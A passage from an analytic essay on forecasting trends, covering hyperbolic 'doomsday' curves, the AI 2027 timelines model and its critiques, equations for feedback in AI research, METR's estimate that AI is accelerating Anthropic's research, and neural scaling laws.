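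| Start of the trend | Years by 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when the rapid growth in training compute began | 14 | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, when time horizons sped up | 2 | 50% |

All three dates are defensible. Someone who wants to know whether AI will keep improving can use an early date, but someone who extends the 3.6-month doubling time relies on a trend that has existed only since 2024.

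The assumption that we are observing a trend at a random moment in its life, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised in the 1990s, is also doubtful. People start charting a trend once it has become impressive, and that may happen at a particular stage of its life.

The main problem is that the rule is meant for cases where we know little beyond a trend's age, and we usually know more. In 1956, American oil output had been growing for 97 years. The rule would have given a 13 percent chance of a lasting peak within 14 years. Hubbert, who knew roughly how much oil there was, predicted the peak much more accurately. For AI, we know that training compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Seven more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 4,000, and most of that increase would have to come from higher spending. Alexander himself reports that forecasters who study the inputs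 in detail expect the current scaling to last a few more years, with self-improving AI as a possible source of growth after that.

Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof onto people who say that AI will never reach a given level. They should either have a model of what will stop it or accept that the trend will probably last for years. That is fair, but the same rule gives the trend an even chance of ending within seven years. The rule also estimates only when a trend will change, not in which direction, and the change can be a speed-up. METR's trend became steeper in 2024, after about five years.

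### Limits that someone could calculate

In a few other fields, people have calculated a ceiling from a known mechanism without waiting for the curve to bend, but nobody has calculated one for the length of task that AI can do.

Epidemics are the clearest case. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, each infects R × s others once only a share s of people can still catch the disease. Growth stops when s falls to 1/R, the point known as herd immunity. For R = 2 that is when half the population has had the disease, and for R = 3 when two thirds have. A forecaster can estimate R from early case counts and get the population from a census, and so estimate the ceiling while cases are still growing exponentially. The calculation fails if people change their behaviour, immunity wears off or the virus evolves, and all of these happened with Covid.

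In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell made of one material. Such a cell cannot use photons with too little energy to free an electron, and it loses as heat any energy the other photons carry beyond that minimum. These and other unavoidable losses limit it to converting about 34 percent of sunlight into electricity. The best silicon cells reach about 28 percent, and no refinement will take them past the limit. But engineers have slightly exceeded 34 percent by stacking two materials that absorb different colours, a design whose own limit is about 45 percent.

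The air speed record rose in the same way, through a series of designs that each had a ceiling. Propellers lose efficiency sharply once their tips move faster than sound, about 340 metres a second near the ground. A tip moves forward with the aircraft as it spins, so if it spins at 250 metres a second, the aircraft can fly at no more than √(340² − 250²), or about 230 metres a second (830 kilometres an hour), before the tip reaches the speed of sound. The fastest piston-engined racers have reached about 850 kilometres an hour. An engineer in the 1930s could have used this calculation to forecast a plateau for propeller aircraft correctly. The same forecast for all aircraft would have been wrong within about a decade, because jets have no propellers. According to Alexander, the record has stalled at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no government or company has wanted to pay for the next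 kind of engine.

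## Faster-than-exponential curves and predicted dates of infinity

Just as a logistic equation contains a ceiling that somebody has to estimate, a hyperbolic equation contains a date on which the quantity becomes infinite. Forecasters have fitted curves of this kind to the human population, the world economy, stock prices and AI, and several have published the dates.

### Why some curves reach infinity

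Growth is exponential when a quantity grows by the same percentage each year, whatever its size. Suppose instead that the percentage rises with size:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), with ε above zero

The growth rate is now kx^ε. If x starts at x₀ with a growth rate of g, the solution is

x = x₀ / (1 − εgt)^(1/ε)

The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(εg), and x becomes infinite. A quantity growing at 2 percent a year today becomes infinite in 50 years if ε is 1, and in 500 years if ε is 0.1. A smaller ε gives a later date, but the date is finite for any positive ε.

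Each doubling of x multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. When ε is 1, the fraction is one half. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next three take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, which is why the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The equation must fail before its date of infinity, but we can't tell from it how long before, or what will happen instead. Growth could become exponential, level off or collapse. It could even be faster than the equation predicts for a while. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), for example, gets a hyperbola only by replacing e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, where y is the population and K the strength of the feedback. The two are close only while Ky is small, so the simplification breaks down as the population approaches infinity. But e^(Ky)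 is larger than 1 + Ky, so putting the exact term back makes the population grow faster, and any slowdown has to come from something outside the equation.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known prediction of this kind appeared in *Science* in November 1960, in a paper whose main author was the physicist Heinz von Foerster.

Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers each individual's rate of reproduction, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that this may be false for a species whose members can communicate. Such a species can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people then make a stronger coalition, and the growth rate rises with the population. They fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

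N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, so each doubling takes about half the time left until the predicted date of infinity. The typical error was 7 percent.

The predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, giving a range of 2021 to 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The margin of error also assumes that the curve has the right form. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fit the data reasonably well.

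To test their equation, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted their date of infinite population to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the equation backwards and found that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They attributed this to weak communication in the distant past, which amounts to admitting that the equation holds only over a limited period. They had no comparable way to find when it would stop holding in the future.

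### How long the curve held

The next table compares the formula with population figures. The 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, and the rest come from Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
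| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula gave. The public health expert Harold Dorn had predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts a news report from *Science*, but he was wrong about total population. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s.

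The two dates differ partly because the growth rate fell behind the formula long before the total did. Under the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it should have passed 2.1 percent in 1979 and kept rising. The real growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1970 and then fell. Because population was ahead of the formula then, it took about two more decades of slower growth to drop behind. Anyone who watched only the total would have thought in 1987 that the formula was working well. For an accelerating curve, the growth rate is the better early test, although it is harder to measure.

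Critics had immediately pointed out that a population cannot physically double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That objection was correct but almost useless for predicting when the formula would fail, because the formula's doubling time does not drop below nine months until 2025, when it predicts a population above 100 billion.

### The brake

The formula could hold only as long as better technology led people to have more children, and eventually it stopped doing so. Von Foerster and colleagues were right that technology would keep most of the world fed. But as incomes rose and education and access to contraception spread, parents chose smaller families. Cohen told Gibbs that the model had not allowed for that choice.

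The 1960 paper proposed ending the growth with a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate about in half, to a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance, though no central mechanism brought it there.

The economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* in October 2026 that the failure was a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Luis Rocha, a researcher who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. He said it was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts, and to urge people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did. TIME had reported in 1960 that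 von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

Rocha is right about the intention, but the paper did not forecast that population growth would slow. It called the peoplo-stat extraordinarily difficult to establish, and expressed considerable confidence that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. The forecast was conditional on people doing nothing, and the data up to 1958 did not show whether they would act. So Birchenall's warning still holds. Someone who had used the curve to plan for 2020 would have prepared for more than 25 billion people, over three times the actual population.

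Yakovenko has since tried to replace the infinity with a finite peak. He plots 1/N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line heading for zero. From 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. He then uses a formula from quantum physics that approaches zero and turns back, which gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The formula fits the data up to 2023 well, but the peak is based on about two decades of departure from the line. The formula also makes population fall after 2030 much as it rose before, a symmetry like the one in the IHME's Covid forecast. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion already, above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly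 lower.

### World output and stock prices

Economic output has also grown faster than exponentially over most of history. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to both population and output, and reasoned that each new technology lets the Earth support more people, who then develop more technology. Their simplest fit put the population's date of infinity in 2078. Fits to two American stock indices gave 2067 and 2068. They then added oscillations to the curves that speed up as the date approaches, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy.

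They acknowledged that many curves fitted the data almost equally well, and they did not expect an infinite population. They thought the date marked an abrupt change to a new regime, and they read the fall in population growth since 1970 as a sign that this change had already begun. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because both rising and falling growth can be counted as evidence for it.

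David Roodman handled the uncertainty better in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2020. He modelled world output since 10,000 BCE with an equation of the form above and added random shocks that accumulate, much as Farmer and Lafond did for the cost of technologies. A surprise such as the Industrial Revolution therefore shifts all later output. The model produces a spread of possible dates of infinity, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and did not offer 2047 as a forecast. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year in recent decades, down from about 5 percent in the 1960s, so its growth has stopped accelerating, as population growth did.

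Didier Sornette has gone further than most and staked the idea on dates soon enough to check. In his theory of bubbles, traders imitate one another, so rising prices attract buyers who push prices up faster. The logarithm of the price follows

log p = A − B(t_c − t)^m, with m between 0 and 1

plus oscillations like those in the population model. The price stays finite at the critical date t_c, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. A bubble can end earlier, but t_c is the most likely time.

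In July 2009 Sornette and colleagues forecast that the rise in Shanghai's main stock index would end, most likely between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August and lost about a fifth of its value in two weeks. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou had used a mirror image of the theory to forecast that American shares would rally briefly and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 instead rose by about a quarter in 2003. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, which would require counting every forecast the method has produced, including warnings of crashes that never came.

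### One metric out of five

The software developer Cam Pedersen gives a half-joking demonstration of how to get a date for AI. Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) starts from five series: scores on a general knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. Pedersen fitted each with a hyperbola plus a constant:

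y = k/(t_s − t) + c

When t_s is very far away, this curve is practically a straight line, and four of the five series fitted best that way, so they gave no date. When all five were fitted together, the best date was the latest one the search allowed. Only the count of papers curved upwards enough to favour a particular date, which was a Tuesday in 2034.

A reader then pointed out that three of the test scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the scores had no effect on it. He says the date depends entirely on the papers, and concludes that the accelerating quantity is human excitement. His exercise is a good parody of a real hazard. A forecaster who tries several measures and keeps one that gives a date will usually find a date, and the published margin of error will not account for the choice of measure.

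### AI 2027's shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included an influential accelerating curve. In one of its forecasts, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI able to do an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a person. They estimated how long a task such a system would have to complete with 80 percent success, and how soon AI would reach that length. Each gave about 40 percent probability to ordinary exponential growth in task length, and about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

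The starting horizon was 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The total time for all the doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This is the equation from the start of the section with ε = 0.15, since 2^(−0.15) is about 0.9.

| Doublings | Months since the start | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 9 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 29 | 256 hours, about six working weeks |
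| 20 | 40 | 130 working years |
| 30 | 43 | 134,000 working years |
| Infinitely many | 45 | Infinite |

The date of infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal points out that the curve would reach infinity on the same day even if today's AI could do only a nanosecond of work. The target also has little effect on the forecast date. Jurkovic required a horizon of a month and a half and Lifland required ten years, 80 times as long. This curve reaches the two targets less than eight months apart, while steady doubling every 4.5 months would reach them 28 months apart.

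This does not make the curve wrong, as titotal acknowledges, because the forecasters used it only until it reached their targets. But the forecast then depends almost entirely on the 10 percent figure, which they set without any margin of error. Their reasons for it were also weak. One was that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week, which nobody had measured. Another was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. If so, titotal replied, progress between releases looks faster than it really is, which counts against the 10 percent figure.

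The data could not show that the shrinking-doublings curve was the right one. titotal fitted METR's horizons with that curve and with another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable parameters, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Valentin2026's apparent evidence for a hyperbola quickly disappeared once gjm fitted both forms by the same method, which points to the same weakness.

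Another objection is that the model counted acceleration twice. It separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research and applied this to every curve, so even the "exponential" one accelerated. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent.

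A weaker objection of titotal's is that an infinite time horizon is absurd, since no task takes a person for ever. But a system with finite abilities would have an infinite horizon if its success rate never fell to the chosen level, however long the task. The forecasters mentioned this possibility, though they doubted that it applied to METR's definition. An infinite horizon would therefore mean that the measure had stopped being useful, and would not be impossible in the way an infinite population is.

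### What the forecasters changed

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published and accepted parts of it. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates and acknowledged that a widely shared graph of the accelerating curve did not represent the model. His revised version, released in June 2025, replaced the 10 percent figure with a range, allowed the acceleration to begin later, and moved his median forecast for the superhuman coder to 2030. titotal welcomed the range but thought most of his objections still stood, because the revised model gave a probability of about 90 percent that acceleration would start at some point, with no new evidence for it.

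The original curve can now be roughly tested. For November 2026, twenty months after its start, it gives an 80 percent horizon of about 12 hours, before any speed-up from AI research. Steady doubling every 4.5 months gives about 5.5 hours. METR's longest horizon that month was 27 hours at 50 percent success, or about seven hours at 80 percent if the usual ratio of four still holds. That falls between the two curves, and METR's measurements are uncertain by about a factor of two, so the test does not show which fits better.

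The group has also graded the scenario as a whole. In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Its headline forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027, in the scenario |
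| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030, Lifland's median |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median (earlier: late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029, Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, all the forecasters |

The scenario's date was never a consensus. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the date was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The milestones also differ. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as one that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher replaces the human researchers as well, so the latest forecast brings a harder milestone forward to 2027.

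In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer relied only on time horizons, and also used measures such as how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They wrote that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They added that people disagree strongly about whether horizons accelerate, and that this leads to vastly different forecasts.

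The November forecast depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. The estimate is better evidence than the shrinking doubling times because it measures the proposed mechanism directly, though at a single company and with a wide margin of error. It shows that AI is speeding up research now, but whether each gain in speed will lead to another depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

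## Diminishing returns and feedback in AI research

When researchers have used up the easiest ideas in a field, each further gain takes more work, so a fixed number of people make slower and slower progress. AI research may avoid this slowdown because better AI systems can do more of the research. Economists have a standard equation for working out which effect is stronger.

### Ideas that get harder to find

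A technology's growth rate can be written as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, the percentage improvement each one adds in a year. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured both for various industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while productivity fell sharply. In its best-known example, Moore's law, doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The straight line on a chart of transistor counts doesn't show that increase, and it would have bent if chip companies had stopped adding researchers.

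Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that ideas are getting "harder" to find only if we measure progress in percentages. A chip researcher today raises transistor density by a much smaller percentage than one in the 1970s did, but adds tens of thousands of times as many transistors per square millimetre. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but the feedback argument depends on how long each doubling takes, so percentages are the right measure for it.

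### The research equation

The usual equation is

dA/dt = θA^φ R^λ

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The parameter λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The parameter φ sets how past progress affects later progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of θA^(φ−1)R^λ, so if φ is below 1, growth keeps slowing when effort is constant.

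The two parameters combine into a single number:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Over about 40 years, chip density doubled some 20 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Cumulative effort doubles as fast as yearly effort when both grow exponentially, so r was nearly 5. Each doubling of effort brought almost five doublings of density, even though ideas became much harder to find. For productivity in the whole American economy, the figures in Bloom and colleagues' paper imply an r of about a third. So r can be far above or far below 1 when ideas are getting harder to find.

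If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). The exponent is positive exactly when r is above 1, in which case growth is faster than exponential and the equation has a finite-time singularity. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that λ is 1, which makes each later doubling take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

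| r | Second doubling | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 15.5 years | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 3.6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

The effect of a small difference in r grows with each doubling. The second doubling takes 7.1 months at r = 0.8 and 5.3 months at r = 1.2, but ten doublings take about four times as long at the lower value. A forecaster therefore needs to know r quite precisely, and it may not stay constant. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, expect returns to worsen as software nears the limit of what a given set of chips can do.

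### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need to know how much effort went into a piece of software and how much better it became. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequently collected data on software research are rare. Computer chess is one exception, for which Epoch's researchers estimate that r is a little under 1. They also warn that progress in one kind of software can come from progress elsewhere, which would make r look higher than it is.

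*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that full automation of AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. Davidson and Houlden then estimated that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They concluded that full automation would probably (about 60 percent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on LessWrong worried that people would mistake the formality of these estimates for evidence.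 The range for r supports this worry, since it includes values that imply a rapid slowdown as well as values that imply an explosion.

Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding how much progress to attribute to labour. Suppose software efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, while researchers' labour grows 1.6-fold and the computing power for their experiments grows fourfold, which are rough figures that people in this debate have used. If all the progress is due to labour, r is about 2.7, which implies an explosion. If labour and computing power contribute equally, the r that matters when only labour grows is about 0.7, which implies a slowdown.

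### One data set and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this by measuring how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They replaced R in the research equation with a function of both inputs:

F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power used for research, L is labour, γ sets their relative weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output. The next table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and computing power stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

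| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double output. Whitfill and Wu show that for any σ below 1, AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips cause explosive growth only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could cause it too, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is that r is above 1.

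Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. The more easily a company can replace people with chips, the more computing power it will buy per employee when researchers' wages rise relative to the price of computing power. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a doubling of relative wages was associated with a sixfold rise in computing power per employee. On this evidence, a shortage of chips would not stop AI from speeding up AI research.

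Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that, as leading models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. They replaced K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, calculated as its research computing power divided by its training computing power. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Because σ cannot be negative in their model, they read the result as zero, which means that extra labour does not help without more large experiments.

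Both estimates use the same purchases of computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more that its share of their costs rose, which suggests that they could substitute it for labor. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of a calculation fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their costs on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. Whether the study supported an intelligence explosion therefore depended on which of two equations was used, a choice made before anyone looked at the data.

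Fit alone isn't enough to choose between the two versions. The version with large experiments has an R² of 0.98, against 0.86 for the other, but it has an extra variable and a flaw in its data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Training computing power therefore appears on both sides of the regression with large experiments, and part of the high R² comes from this overlap. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make that version's estimate badly wrong.

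The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculate the price of computing power. It ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 in most of their checks but falls to 0.89 with a different price calculation. They describe this result as similar to the others, but it is below 1, which by their own condition rules out an explosion unless φ is above 1.

The disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models, and purchase records don't contain that information. If AI systems become better than people at learning from small experiments, a shortage of chips will matter less.

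### Measuring the speed-up directly

In late 2026 METR and Google DeepMind each reported on whether AI had already sped up AI development. METR assessed Anthropic, where a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

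The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions determine the distance between scores on the index, so the question is again whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress.

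Including other developers' models cut the estimate to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, and another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period just before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

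METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but this was a subjective judgment, and it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check the estimate, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up of research below a factor of two, while the private version had a central estimate only just below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning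 threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, reached a different conclusion about its own laboratory. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

The two reports are compatible because they cover different companies, and one could have sped up while the other had not. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is also what one would expect if Anthropic had sped up more than the rest.

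DeepMind's position may also be changing. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He was describing AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. A laboratory can rely heavily on such help while its overall pace stays on trend, and the article gives no measurement to compare with the October report.

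### Why a speed-up does not reveal r

Working back from faster progress to faster research again requires choosing an equation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a model's capability depends on both software and training computing power. If computing power grows at its old pace and overall progress doubles, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that σ is 1, so labour must have sped up by the square of this factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up, she estimates a labour speed-up of about ten times.

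That figure is close to the average from informal polls of Anthropic's employees, who reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match also depends on σ. If σ is 2, labour would have to speed up only three to six times for software to improve three times as fast, but if σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, no amount of labour would be enough. If METR is right about the cause, its result counts against the version of Whitfill and Wu's study in which labour is useless without more large experiments, unless AI has also been helping researchers learn more from each experiment.

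None of this determines r, because r doesn't affect the start of a speed-up. Suppose λ is 1 and research effort suddenly doubles, then grows at its usual rate. The pace of progress doubles at once, whatever r is. The gain then fades as researchers use up ideas faster, and it fades more slowly when r is higher. If software efficiency normally doubles every year, the pace falls to one and a half times the normal rate after about three and a half months when r is 0.5, and after about 14 months when r is 2.

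Anthropic's faster pace has lasted for about a year, but this does not by itself show that r is high, because models improved throughout the year and so the effective research effort kept rising. A low r with quickly growing help from AI would produce the same steady doubling of pace as a high r with slower-growing help. Telling them apart would require knowing how much AI contributed each month, and the public evidence on that is a set of polls and an estimate whose basis Anthropic redacted.

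Even a good estimate of r from the past year would describe research that people still lead. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI both does more research per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. While such tasks remain, a shortage of human labour limits what more AI labour can achieve. That limit disappears once AI can do every task, so the feedback could become stronger as automation proceeds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages that could weaken it instead, including shortages of computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers.

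Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best available evidence that the feedback will persist for now, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Experiments inside AI companies could measure σ better than fitting curves to the companies' past purchases, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to do this. A company could, for example, give similar research teams the same AI help but different amounts of computing power, and compare their progress. The results would show how far labour can replace chips at today's scale, but r would still have to be estimated from how quickly the gains fade.

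## Power laws linking computing power, prediction error and ability

The parameters of the research equation come from purchase records, staff polls and a handful of software histories. Researchers have measured much more carefully how a language model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, depends on the resources used to train it. A laboratory can train dozens of small models with different amounts of these resources, hold everything else fixed and measure how the loss changes. The resulting "scaling laws" are the nearest thing AI has to a physical regularity.

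### How loss falls with computing power

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets). Loss L fell as a power of C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

L = aC^(−0.05)

Here a is a constant that depends on the text. Loss also fell as a power of the number of weights (exponent 0.076) and of the amount of text (exponent 0.095), as long as nothing else was in short supply. Some of these relationships stayed straight on logarithmic axes over more than seven powers of ten.

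The exponents are very small. With an exponent of −0.05, cutting the loss by 10 percent takes about 8.2 times as much computing power (0.9^(−20)), and halving it takes about a million times as much (2^20). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, quoted the latter figure on the 80,000 Hours podcast and called it a pretty bad scaling relationship. His essay *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, puts the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times the computing power each. By the formula, each step should have lowered the loss by about 19 percent.

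In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The fitted curve closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. Forecasts over so wide a range are rarely this accurate, though OpenAI was predicting a model that it was building itself, with methods it had already chosen.

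### Two teams and two recipes

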